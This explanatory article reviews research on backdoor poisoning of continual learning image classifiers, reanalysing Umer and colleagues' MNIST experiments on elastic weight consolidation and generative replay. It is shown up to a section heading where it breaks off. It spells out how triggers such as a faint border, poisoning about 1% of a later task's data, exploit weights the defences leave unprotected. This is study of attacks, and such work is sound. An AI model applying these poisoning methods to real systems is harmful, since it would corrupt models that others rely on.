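# Backdoor poisoning, targeted forgetting and false memories in continual learning systems

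## Continual learning, forgetting and backdoors: the basics

Continual learning is the training of a single machine learning model on one task after another, usually without access to the data of earlier tasks. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks lowers the model's accuracy on earlier ones. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a few training examples that carry a small mark, called the trigger, and a false label. The trained model then gives that label to other inputs with the mark. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) brought the two subjects together in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*. They poisoned later tasks of a continual learner and made it fail on marked images from an earlier task. Later work has extended the attack to other learners and tested how long such a backdoor lasts.

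The practical reason for continual learning is cost. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that when new data arrive, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on the old and new data together. A network that could learn from the new data alone would save much of that expense.

### Why networks forget

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps that lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples. When the examples change, the steps lower the loss on the new examples, and nothing keeps the parameters near the values that worked for the old ones, so the network can forget what it learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic forgetting even after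 a little training on new data. Hinton and colleagues had conjectured in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) split MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, into five tasks: 0 against 1, 2 against 3, and so on up to 8 against 9. They trained a small network on each pair in turn, without returning to earlier pairs. When the network then had to identify which of the ten digits an image showed, it was right 19.90% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. A network that recognised only 8 and 9 would get almost exactly the same score. The small network reached 97.94% when it always trained on the data from all tasks so far, so it was large enough to learn all ten digits, and the low score came from the sequential training.

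*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) illustrates training on two tasks as a path across a plot whose axes are two parameters. Training on the first task ends at a point where that task's loss is low. Training on the second task then moves the parameters to lower the second task's loss, which may raise the first task's loss. The plot also shows another end point where both losses are low. The first task depends mostly on one of the two parameters, so a learner that holds that parameter nearly fixed and changes the other can solve both tasks.

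### Three settings

How severe forgetting appears depends on what the model is asked to do at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three such settings, and the papers on backdoors use the same names for them.

In task-incremental learning, each test input comes with the identity of its task. Given an image from the 0-against-1 task, the model chooses only between 0 and 1. The network can have separate output units for each task on top of shared layers. Plain sequential training on the split digits still scores 87.19% in this setting, compared with 50% for guessing.

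In domain-incremental learning, the model is not told which task it faces, but all tasks use the same output labels and only the inputs change. Learning to drive in one kind of weather after another is an example. For the split digits, the model must decide whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd, and accuracy with plain training falls to 59.21%. Another common benchmark, permuted MNIST, fits this setting most naturally because every task uses all ten digits but applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels.

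In class-incremental learning, the model again gets no task identity, and every new task brings new labels. The model has to choose among all the classes introduced so far, including classes that never appeared together in training. The 19.90% above comes from this setting.

Shared labels can also help an attacker. In domain-incremental learning, the output unit for "class 0" serves every task, so a trigger that points to class 0 in the fifth task also points to a valid answer in the first. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, give this fixed set of labels as one reason poison in one task can reach another. When each task has its own output units, the attacker has no such shared target.

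### Elastic weight consolidation

Regularization-based methods add a penalty to the loss for changing parameters on which earlier tasks depend. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. The network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

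where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\theta_i$ for one of them. The first term is the ordinary loss on the new task. In the second, $\theta_i^*$ is the parameter's value at the end of the previous task, $I_i$ is an estimate of its importance to earlier tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old tasks count against the new one. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues write $\lambda/2$, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$.) They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back towards its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important parameter. If one parameter has a hundred times the importance of another, moving it by 0.1 costs as much as moving the other by 1.

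EWC works because its penalty is stiffer for some parameters than for others. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues put the same penalty on every parameter, the network retained more of its first permuted MNIST task but could not learn the second one properly, because too few parameters were free to change. When they weighted the penalty by importance, the network retained the first task and learned the second. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that shares the original paper's title, confirmed that EWC substantially reduces forgetting but makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

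The importance estimate has a probabilistic justification. Given the first task's data, some parameter values are more probable than others. EWC approximates this distribution with a separate bell curve for each parameter, centred on $\theta_i^*$. A narrow curve means that small changes to the parameter would do a lot of harm. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is, up to a constant, the squared penalty in the formula. EWC estimates how narrow each curve is from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. It computes each diagonal entry by taking the derivative of the log-probability of a label with respect to the parameter, squaring it, and averaging over the old task's training examples. A parameter that barely affects the network's outputs gets an importance near zero.

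Implementations of EWC calculate the Fisher information differently. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the original EWC paper does not specify the calculation, and the most common version is a cruder approximation than necessary. Umer and colleagues describe theirs as the squared derivative of the loss at the end of the previous task. The choice probably matters little for simple image benchmarks, because van de Ven and Tolias found that it hardly affected their MNIST results.

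Synaptic Intelligence, the method of Zenke and colleagues, uses the same kind of penalty but measures each parameter's importance throughout training, whereas EWC estimates it once at the end of a task. It credits each parameter with its share of the fall in the loss, then divides that credit by the squared distance the parameter moved. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), which still uses the method, explains that a parameter counts for more if it lowered the loss with less movement.

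These formulas include no check on whether a label is correct. A mislabelled example enters the new-task loss like any other, and when the task ends, the importance estimate protects whatever the network learned from it. Umer and colleagues set out to exploit this weakness in EWC.

### Generative replay

Replay methods mix examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one. These can be stored real examples, but memory limits or privacy may rule this out. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, therefore trained a second network, the generator, to produce imitations of earlier inputs. When a new task arrives, the generator produces imitations and the old classifier labels them. The classifier then trains on these labeled imitations along with the new data. The generator trains on the same mix of inputs so that it can later imitate the new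 task too.

Shin and colleagues left the proportion of old to new as an adjustable ratio. Van de Ven and Tolias tied it to the number of tasks, and Umer and Polikar adopted the same weighting for their attacks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks so far, including the new one. At the second task, the new and replayed data have equal weight. By the fifth, the new data have a weight of one fifth and the replayed data four fifths. An attacker who poisons the fifth task's data therefore influences a term with only a fifth of the total weight, while the generator keeps supplying clean imitations of the earlier tasks.

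Distillation changes the labels on the replayed images. Plain generative replay labels each image with only the old classifier's top choice, such as "3". With distillation, the label is the old classifier's full list of probabilities, perhaps 90% for "3", 8% for "8" and very little for the rest, and the new classifier learns to reproduce that list. This passes on more of what the old classifier had learned about which digits resemble each other.

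Van de Ven and Tolias compared all these methods on the split digits. The table gives each method's average percentage test accuracy over the five tasks.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 |
| Generative replay | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |
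| Generative replay with distillation | 99.61 | 96.83 | 91.79 |
| Joint training on all tasks so far | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

EWC and Synaptic Intelligence prevent almost no forgetting in the class-incremental version and little in the domain-incremental one. They do much better on permuted MNIST in the domain-incremental setting, where EWC reaches 94.31% accuracy, against 78.51% for plain training. Attacks on these methods are therefore only meaningful where the methods retain earlier tasks, since an attacker can't make a learner forget a task it has already forgotten. Generative replay works well in all three settings, but MNIST digits are easy to imitate, and van de Ven and colleagues warn that good generators are hard to train on more complex images.

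### An ordinary backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated backdoors in networks that train once on a fixed dataset. In their MNIST experiment, they copied a random share of the training images and added a trigger to the bottom right corner of each copy, either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. That corner is always dark in the originals, so no clean image contains the trigger by accident. They gave the copies false labels and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. At test time, an attacker can make the network misclassify an image by brightening the same pixels.

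The single-pixel trigger worked for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoor raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, from 0.5% for a network trained without it. On images with the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Another version of the attack, which made the network label each marked digit as the next one up, had an average failure rate of 0.56%. Some filters in the network's first layer seemed to respond specifically to the trigger, so the network had apparently learned it as a visual feature.

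The attack worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set. But Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker who runs the training and can adjust its settings, which they had to do in some runs. Umer and colleagues assume an attacker who can only tamper with the data, and they poison 1% of a task's examples.

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which it gives the attacker's label. The attacker wants both to be high. In each of the 90 experiments on digits, the success rate was at least 99.91%. Some papers instead report accuracy on triggered inputs, which falls as the attack succeeds more often but rarely reaches zero. With ten equally common classes, a backdoor that sends every triggered image to one class still leaves 10% accuracy, because the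 images that belong to that class count as correct.

High accuracy on clean inputs distinguishes a backdoored model from one that poisoning has simply made worse. Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training, where poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Testing that model on held-out images will reveal the problem. A backdoored model passes the same test because the held-out images don't contain the trigger.

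In a targeted attack on a continual learner, the attacker picks one task on which the model should fail, which *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) calls the target task. A model that has forgotten this task becomes less accurate on its clean images, while a model that has only acquired a backdoor still classifies those images correctly and errs when the trigger appears. Both can score low on triggered images, so distinguishing them requires testing on clean images too.

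Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which require no tampering with training. To make an adversarial example, the attacker computes a small change to an input that causes a trained network to misclassify it, often using the network's parameters. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the mark before training, which then teaches the network to associate it with the false label. Umer and Polikar could therefore attack without knowing any parameters, even with a mark too faint for the human eye to see.

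### Where the name "false memory" comes from

In psychology, the misinformation effect occurs when misleading information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it. Sometimes another person deliberately keeps supplying that information until the victim accepts the false version. Umer and colleagues saw a parallel in a network that learns a task from clean data, receives false information during later training, and then gives wrong answers on the earlier task. They called the result a false memory.

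They did not mean "false memory" literally. The 2020 paper concedes that "it may be unreasonable to ascribe psychological properties" to artificial neural networks, and in 2022 two of its three authors wrote that they "certainly do not ascribe psychological or biological properties" to them. The parallel is also loose because a person with a false memory misremembers the event whenever it comes up, whereas a successfully backdoored network gives the right answer about the earlier task unless someone adds the mark.

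## The 2020 experiment: a small square against elastic weight consolidation

Umer and colleagues trained a network with EWC on five tasks in sequence and attacked Task 1 after the network had learned it. The training data for Task 1 was clean, but during later tasks the attacker added a few images with a 3×3-pixel grey square and a false label. When the attacker put the same square on Task 1 test images, the network misclassified many of them.

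The experiment used permuted and split MNIST. The square covers 9 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and is clearly visible; fainter triggers came a year later. Images marked with the square made up 1% of a poisoned task's training data. In permuted MNIST, where every task uses all 60,000 training images, that is about 600 images. Split MNIST tasks are much smaller. The task of telling 2 from 3 has 12,089 training images, according to the digit counts in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017), so 1% is only about 120.

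Umer and colleagues varied how long the attack lasted. The attacker poisons every task after the first in the sustained scenario, only some of them in the short-term scenario, and just one in the acute scenario. On permuted MNIST, the sustained attack therefore adds about 2,400 marked images in total, and the acute attack about 600.

The attacker never touches the training data of Task 1. Umer and Polikar explained in 2021 that tampering with the target task's own data could be too easy to detect. It would also be an ordinary backdoor, a version they call trivial in their 2022 paper because the marked training and test images would come from the same distribution. The 2020 experiment tests whether a mark the network learned on one kind of image also works on another. If it does, the attacker can pick a victim task long after its training has finished.

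### The poisoned loss

EWC minimizes the loss on the new task plus a penalty for moving parameters that earlier tasks depend on. The attack changes only the first of these terms. When the network trains on task $t$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}\big(X^t \cup X_b^t,\; y^t \cup y_b^t\big) + \lambda \sum_i I_{t-1,i}\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_{t-1,i}^*\big)^2$$

Here $X^t$ and $y^t$ are the task's real images and labels, $X_b^t$ are the marked images, and $y_b^t$ are their false labels. The attacker needs only write access to the training data and has no access to the penalty, the importance estimates or the network's parameters.

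Even at a poison rate of 1%, the network sees marked images often. Van de Ven and Tolias, whose EWC implementation Umer and colleagues used, trained on batches of 128 images. At that size, a batch holds 1.3 marked images on average, and nearly three batches in four hold at least one. Clean images without the square also give the network no reason to unlearn the link between the square and the false label. Once the network classifies the clean images well, their loss is close to zero, and the marked images account for much of the remaining loss.

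The poisoned term doesn't include Task 1 and only trains the network to react to a square. The attacker chooses Task 1 as the target at test time by adding the square to its images. Marked images from a poisoned task should be at least as easy to misdirect as those from Task 1, since the network saw the square on similar images during training. Umer and colleagues therefore claim that the attacker can make the network forget any task.

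### How a square from a later task reaches Task 1

The first requirement is that the square occupies the same pixels in both tasks, because the network does not detect squares independently of their position. Each pixel has its own weights to the first layer of hidden units, and training on the poisoned task adjusts the weights from the nine pixels that the square covers. If the same nine pixels light up in a Task 1 image, the adjusted weights act on that image too.

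EWC ought to resist this, since its purpose is to keep later training from disturbing Task 1. The importance formula has a gap, though, at exactly the pixels that attackers favour. Let $x_k$ be the brightness of pixel $k$, and $w_{jk}$ the weight from that pixel to hidden unit $j$. The derivative that EWC squares and averages to get the weight's importance is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_{jk}} = \delta_j\, x_k$$

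where $\delta_j$ is the derivative of the same log-probability with respect to the total input of unit $j$. Suppose pixel $k$ is black in every Task 1 image, as most pixels around the edge of an MNIST digit are. Then $x_k = 0$ throughout, the importance is zero, and the penalty on changing that weight is zero for any value of $\lambda$. EWC leaves the weight entirely free.

The zero value of black pixels also keeps the backdoor hidden. On an unmarked Task 1 image, the altered weights multiply black pixels and contribute nothing, so the network classifies the image as it did before. On a marked image, those pixels are grey and the weights take effect. Because the edges are black in every split MNIST task, only the marked images, 1% of the data, train these weights.

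This argument covers only the first layer, and it assumes the square sits where no Task 1 digit reaches. Deeper weights matter for Task 1, and EWC protects them by penalizing changes. A strong enough gradient from the marked images can still move them a little.

Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels differently for each task, and Umer and colleagues do not say whether they added the square before or after the shuffle. If they added it before, its nine pixels would scatter to different places in every task, and the marked Task 1 images would light up pixels that had never carried the trigger in training. It is hard to see why the attack would work in that case. If they added it after, the square would sit in the same place in all five tasks, which fits their results much better. Even then, shuffling moves parts of the digits onto pixels that used to be black, so clean images also train the weights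 under the square and may interfere with what the network learns from the marked images.

The tasks might also share labels. In permuted MNIST, every task uses the digits 0 to 9 as labels, so "the square means 0" is a meaningful rule in all five tasks. It isn't in split MNIST, where Task 1 has only the labels 0 and 1 and a later task might have only 2 and 3. But tasks can share digit labels without sharing output units. Umer and Polikar later described the 2020 experiment as task-incremental, and in that setting van de Ven and Tolias gave each task its own output units and trained only those of the current task. If the 2020 experiment used that design, the false label in Task 3 and the same digit in Task 1 belong to different output units.

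The attack would then have to work entirely through the hidden layers. Let $v_c$ be the weights that turn activity in the last hidden layer into a score for class $c$. If adding the square to a Task 1 image changes that activity by $\Delta$, the score changes by $v_c \cdot \Delta$. The network makes a mistake if these changes favour a wrong class strongly enough. The attacker could reliably cause such mistakes, but no part of the training would tie them to the label the attacker wanted, because the network fixed $v_c$ during Task 1, before it had seen any marked images.

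Shared hidden layers can cause this kind of damage. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a classifier for American traffic signs, retrained it to recognise Swedish ones, and found that it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. The features that responded to the trigger had carried over, even though the old labels were gone. Gu and colleagues introduced the poison before the new task, the reverse of the order in the 2020 attack.

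### What the permuted MNIST results imply

Umer and colleagues put the square on 10%, 25% or 50% of the Task 1 test images and reported a single accuracy for marked and unmarked images together. With half of the images marked, accuracy was 68.64% after the sustained attack, 90.43% after the short-term one and 91.36% after the acute one. Accuracy on clean Task 1 images was about 98%.

The mixed figures hide how well the trigger works, but simple arithmetic recovers it. Let $p$ be the share of test images with the square, $c$ the accuracy on clean images, $a$ the accuracy on marked ones and $A$ the reported mixture. Then

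$$A = (1-p)\,c + p\,a \qquad\text{and so}\qquad a = \frac{A - (1-p)\,c}{p}$$

For the sustained attack this gives $(0.6864 - 0.5 \times 0.98)/0.5$, or about 0.39.

| Scenario | Later tasks poisoned | Reported accuracy, half the images marked | Calculated accuracy on marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | All four | 68.64% | about 39% |
| Short-term | Some | 90.43% | about 83% |
| Acute | One | 91.36% | about 85% |

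The sustained attack makes the network misclassify about 61% of the marked images, compared with 2% of the clean ones. This is a serious failure, but the attack falls well short of full control over the marked images, which would leave accuracy on them near 10%. The short-term and acute attacks are far weaker, and after either one the network still classifies more than 80% of the marked images correctly.

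These error rates also limit how high the attack success rate could have been. If the marked images include all ten digits equally, about a tenth already belong to the attacker's chosen class and can't count as redirected. If every error went to the attacker's label, the sustained attack would have redirected about two thirds of the remaining images, and the acute attack about one in six. The true rates could be lower, because some errors may have gone to other digits.

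The square itself might cause some of the damage, even without poisoning, because a grey block can cover part of a stroke or confuse a network that wasn't trained on images containing one. Umer and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to test an unpoisoned network on marked images, but their three scenarios offer a partial substitute. The acutely attacked network was tested on Task 1 images with the same square, and its accuracy fell by only about 13 percentage points. If the square alone does roughly the same harm to each network, it explains at most 13 of the 59 points lost under the sustained attack, so poisoning must account for most of that loss. These results don't show how much of the 13-point drop under the acute attack was due to poisoning.

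### The "amount of forgetting"

According to the paper's abstract, the attacker can "control the amount of forgetting of any task" once the network has learned the trigger. In the sustained scenario, measured accuracy does fall steadily as the attacker marks more test images. With 39% accuracy on marked images and 98% on clean ones, the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 92% when the attacker marks a tenth of the images, 83% for a quarter and 69% for half.

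The network itself doesn't change as the share of marked images rises, however. The same calculation applied to the sustained results at 10%, 25% and 50% gives nearly the same accuracy on marked images each time. Apart from sampling error, that accuracy has to stay the same, because a trained network classifies each image separately, regardless of how many others carry a square. The attacker lowers the overall accuracy by increasing the share of marked images in the average.

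The near-constant value is still a useful check on the arithmetic, allowing for noise. When the attacker marks 10% of Task 1's 10,000 test images, only 1,000 images carry the square, and chance alone makes the accuracy on them uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points. The formula also multiplies any error in the clean accuracy by nine at $p = 0.1$, so an error of 0.1 points on clean images shifts the result for marked images by 0.9 points. At $p = 0.5$ the two errors are equal in size.

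Writing the formula as $A = c - p\,(c - a)$ separates lost knowledge of Task 1, which lowers $c$, from a backdoor, which lowers only $a$. In a plot of $A$ against $p$, lost knowledge lowers the starting point of the line, and a backdoor makes the line steeper.

A score that mixes clean and triggered images doesn't separate forgetting from a learned response to the trigger. In the task-incremental setting, van de Ven and Tolias measured 81.79% average accuracy on ten permuted tasks after plain sequential training, against 94.74% with EWC. Those images had no trigger, so the gap reflects forgetting. The sustained attack produced a lower score, 68.64%, but the attacked network still scored about 98% on the clean images of Task 1. By that measure, EWC worked as intended, since the network retained the first task through four more, all of them poisoned, although it also learned to respond to a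 grey square.

If the network has forgotten Task 1, the natural remedy is to retrain it on Task 1 data, but if it has a backdoor, retraining on unmarked images mostly repeats what it has already learned. The harm from a backdoor also depends on whether the attacker can get the square onto real inputs. A loss of accuracy on clean inputs does harm without the square, and other attacks, which need no trigger, aim to cause that loss.

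### Split MNIST and the acute attack

On split MNIST, Umer and colleagues report that the acute attack is more severe than the sustained one. This would be strange, because the sustained attack poisons every later task and so does everything the acute attack does and more. On permuted MNIST, the sustained attack was much more severe, as expected.

The same calculation puts accuracy on marked images at about 54% after both the acute and the sustained attack, so the trigger is equally effective in both. Accuracy on clean images is lower in the acute case, at 96.36% compared with 98.58% in the sustained case. With half of the images marked, that gap lowers the acute attack's mixed score by about 1.1 percentage points. The acute attack looks more severe mostly because the network it acted on was already slightly worse at Task 1, even without the square.

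A value of 54% probably also means that neither attack could have done more damage. Task 1 here is 0 against 1, and the MNIST test set has 980 zeros and 1,135 ones. A network that answered "1" to every image would be right 53.7% of the time, very close to the calculated figure. If so, the square would override the digit completely, and the network would label every marked 0 as a 1. The marked 1s would count as correct because they were 1s already, and poisoning three more tasks could not make the result worse.

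Accuracy alone doesn't prove that reading. A network that guessed at random on marked images would score 50%, which is close to the observed accuracy. And if each task has its own output units, the square could push every Task 1 image toward the same answer without the attacker having chosen which. Counting how many marked zeros the network called "1" would show whether it was guessing at random. Repeating the attack with the opposite false label, and checking whether the answers flipped, would show whether the attacker controls which answer the network gives.

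A single poisoned task reduced accuracy on marked split MNIST images to the level of guessing, while 85% of marked permuted MNIST images were still classified correctly. The paper calls the vulnerability "very acute" because poisoning 1% of one task's data is enough, a description that fits the split MNIST result well but the permuted MNIST result poorly. The pixel shuffles in permuted MNIST are a plausible cause of the difference, since they make the later tasks look nothing like the first and put clean strokes where the square goes. The number of classes may also matter, because a push toward one answer has to overcome only one alternative when there are two classes, but nine when there are ten.

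The remaining gap of 2.2 points in clean accuracy, if it is real, means the acute attack caused a little genuine forgetting along with the backdoor. But the tables have no error bars, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if Umer and colleagues trained the networks again. As a rough guide, van de Ven and Tolias's average accuracy for EWC on task-incremental split MNIST had a standard error of 0.22 points over 20 runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about one point between runs ($0.22 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.98$). Their figure is an average over five tasks, and accuracy on one task presumably varies more, so two single runs could easily differ by 2.2 points without an attack.

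EWC's performance on this benchmark is also sensitive to $\lambda$. Van de Ven and Tolias got good results only with values several orders of magnitude larger than researchers usually try. They suggest this is because the two-digit tasks are so easy that the gradients, and therefore the importance estimates, are tiny by the end of training. Several earlier groups had reported much worse performance for EWC on split MNIST. Small differences in how well the network retains Task 1 are therefore weak evidence about poisoning.

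The missing error bars matter less for the main findings than for ranking the weaker attacks. A fall from 98% to 39% on marked permuted images, or to 54% on marked split ones, is far larger than any variation that van de Ven and Tolias saw in EWC. But the short-term and acute attacks on permuted MNIST differ by less than one point in mixed accuracy and about two points on marked images, and partial backdoors may well vary by more than that from run to run. The agreement between the three shares of marked images shows only that the calculation gives a stable answer for that attack. It doesn't show what a second training run would produce. In their 2021 follow-up, Umer and Polikar ran each attack ten times and reported the standard deviations.

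## The 2021 and 2022 experiments: faint triggers and generative replay

In 2021, Umer and Polikar replaced the visible grey square with a trigger that people can't see and tested it on five learning methods: EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, generative replay with and without distillation, and Online EWC, a variant that keeps one running importance estimate for all earlier tasks. The attacker still poisoned 1% of the training data in every task after the first. In 2022, they restricted the poison to the last of five tasks and also tested the attack on colour images.

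The networks no longer receive the task label of a test image, so the experiments are domain-incremental or class-incremental. Rotation MNIST replaces permuted MNIST. Its first task has upright digits, and each later task rotates all ten digits by its own random angle of up to 60 degrees.

### A border too faint to see

On MNIST, the trigger is a frame around the edge of the image, 5 pixels wide in the 2022 version. Most pixels there are black, which is 0 on a scale where white is 1. The attacker raises them to 0.03, or about 8 of the usual 256 grey levels.

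The frame is faint but large, covering 460 of the 784 pixels and leaving only an 18×18 block inside it. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, so if every border pixel has the same weight $w$, the frame changes the unit's total by $460 \times 0.03 \times w = 13.8w$. With the same weights, the 3×3 square would add only $9w$ even if it were pure white. A network can therefore get as strong a signal from the invisible frame as from the visible square if training moves the border weights in the same direction.

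Training could be slow to do that, because such dim pixels produce small gradients. The optimizer probably helps. Van de Ven and Tolias trained on these benchmarks with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients still take nearly full-sized steps.

Rotated MNIST also suits a border trigger, because turning a centred digit leaves most of the border black and EWC barely constrains the weights connected to those pixels. Permuted MNIST scatters strokes over the whole image. This may be why the faint frame worked better than the square. After the sustained attack of 2020, the network still classified about 39% of marked Task 1 images correctly, compared with almost none for EWC in 2021. But Umer and Polikar changed the trigger, the benchmark and the test setting together, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

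Photographs have no black edge to write on. For colour images, the attacker makes a copy $r_f$ of the clean image $x$, sets a frame of its pixels to one, and adds a small fraction of this copy to the original:

$$x_m = x + \epsilon\, r_f$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, each pixel in the frame gains 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels, and everything inside the frame becomes 1% brighter. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the frame is visible.

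The 2021 paper suggests that such a tag could make an autonomous vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. That seems unlikely, because the frame runs around the edge of the picture, wherever the sign is, so a sticker on the sign could not produce it. The attacker would have to alter the digital image between the camera and the network, and the change would have to survive any compression or resizing. Neither paper tests this. The trigger's faintness can also work against the attacker. The defence in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023) overpowers the weak pattern with a stronger, visible one.

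### Why replay calls for a different attack

Against EWC, the attacker marks images from the task the network is currently learning. Umer and Polikar argue that generative replay has a "built-in, natural defense" against this version of the attack, because it keeps training the network on correctly labelled imitations of Task 1 images.

By the fifth task, the attacker's marked images have about 0.2% of the total loss weight, because they make up 1% of the new data, which has one fifth of the weight. If the generator imitates the four earlier tasks equally often, clean Task 1 images have 20%, a hundred times as much.

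The simple attack trains the network to answer "0" when a Task 5 image has a border, so it also depends on the border having the same effect on Task 1 images. Replay strengthens the network's correct response to Task 1 images, and an association learned from Task 5 images may be too weak to override it. But none of the replayed images has a border, so replay never directly trains the network against the attacker's rule.

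An attacker who knows that the learner uses replay can exploit this gap. The attacker takes training images from Task 1, leaving out class 0, adds the border, labels them 0, and puts them into the data of a later task. The network then trains on an imitation "3" with no border, labeled 3, and a real "3" with a border, labeled 0. It can fit both by making its answer depend on the border. As with EWC, the clean images add little to the loss once the network has fitted them, so it hardly matters that they are weighted a hundred times as heavily.

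Neither paper reports results for the simple attack on a replay learner, so the argument for the natural defence is reasonable but has no measurements to support it.

In the 2021 version, replay might have helped the attacker. The generator also trains on the poisoned data, so it could learn to draw borders. The old classifier, which already has the backdoor, would label those images 0, and the new classifier would learn the backdoor from them again in every later task. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, found that a generator can pass on a fixed trigger in this way. They put a white square in the corner of some training images, and the generator reproduced it at nearly the same rate. When they backdoored a quarter of the images, a new classifier trained on the generator's output had an attack success rate of 100%.

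A faint border on 1% of the images is much easier for a generator to lose than a white square on 25%, and Kang and colleagues ran this test with a different kind of generator. Umer and Polikar used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. Whether the generator reproduces the border matters less in the 2022 experiment, because the first four tasks are clean and the generator has no borders to pass on when the fifth begins. The attack still worked about as well as before, so it doesn't depend on the generator reproducing the trigger.

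### How unrelated is the other task?

According to the 2022 abstract, the attacker can put the trigger into the data of "even a single possibly unrelated task". For replay learners, the phrase describes only where the attacker hides the poison. The poisoned images themselves come from the target task, as do the images the attacker marks at test time. This makes the attack similar to the ordinary backdoor that the same paper calls trivial.

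It also makes the attack harder. The attacker needs images from Task 1, or very similar ones, when the learner no longer has them. The border is invisible, but it doesn't hide the rest of the image. In split MNIST, the last task consists of 8s and 9s, so anyone who looked through the data would notice the handwritten 1s that the attacker adds. In the class-incremental version, the poisoned examples are labeled 0, which doesn't belong to the last task, so checking the labels alone would catch them.

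For EWC and its relatives, the poison does come from another task. But on rotation MNIST, that task has the same ten digits at another angle, and Umer and Polikar write that the attacker exploits how related the tasks are. The better evidence for unrelated images is still the 2020 split MNIST experiment, where a square added to other pairs of digits also worked as a trigger on 0s and 1s. That experiment used a visible trigger and EWC, so it doesn't show that unrelated images would work against replay.

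The abstract also claims that the attacker can strike "at any point in time", but in both papers the poisoned data always include the final task, and the test follows immediately. Umer and Polikar call an attack on the first task after all the others the most challenging scenario. It is the hardest in one respect, because replay gives new data the least weight at the end, but the easiest in another, because no later training can weaken the backdoor.

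### Results on digits

At test time the attacker marks every Task 1 image except those of class 0, the class named by the false label. Umer and Polikar report accuracy on the whole Task 1 test set. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for attacked models are averages over ten runs.

| Benchmark and setting | Method | No attack | Every later task poisoned (2021) | Last task poisoned (2022) |
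|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST, domain-incremental | EWC | 88 | 9.7 | 10 |
| | Online EWC | 87 | 9.7 | 11 |
| | Synaptic Intelligence | 88 | 11.1 | 14 |
| | Generative replay | 95 | 11.6 | 11 |
| | Replay with distillation | 97 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Generative replay | 96 | 44.9 | 46 |
| | Replay with distillation | 98 | 45.4 | 45 |
| Rotation MNIST, class-incremental | Generative replay | 73 | 8.9 | 8 |
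| | Replay with distillation | 80 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | Generative replay | 84 | 42.0 | 43 |
| | Replay with distillation | 95 | 43.0 | 44 |

Poisoning three extra tasks gains the attacker almost nothing, except perhaps against Synaptic Intelligence. The regularization-based methods are missing from the lower rows because they fail there even without an attack.

Standard deviations across the ten runs are mostly below one percentage point, and never above two for Task 1 in this table. This addresses the concern about single runs in the 2020 results. The unattacked figures have no standard deviations and are the same in both papers apart from rounding, so they may be single runs. On split MNIST in the domain-incremental setting, accuracy on Task 3 with plain generative replay was 88.95% without an attack and 91.57% with one. Poison is unlikely to have improved the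 network, so the gap is probably noise. Clean accuracy on the other four tasks generally changes by no more than a few points in either direction.

### Where the accuracy bottoms out

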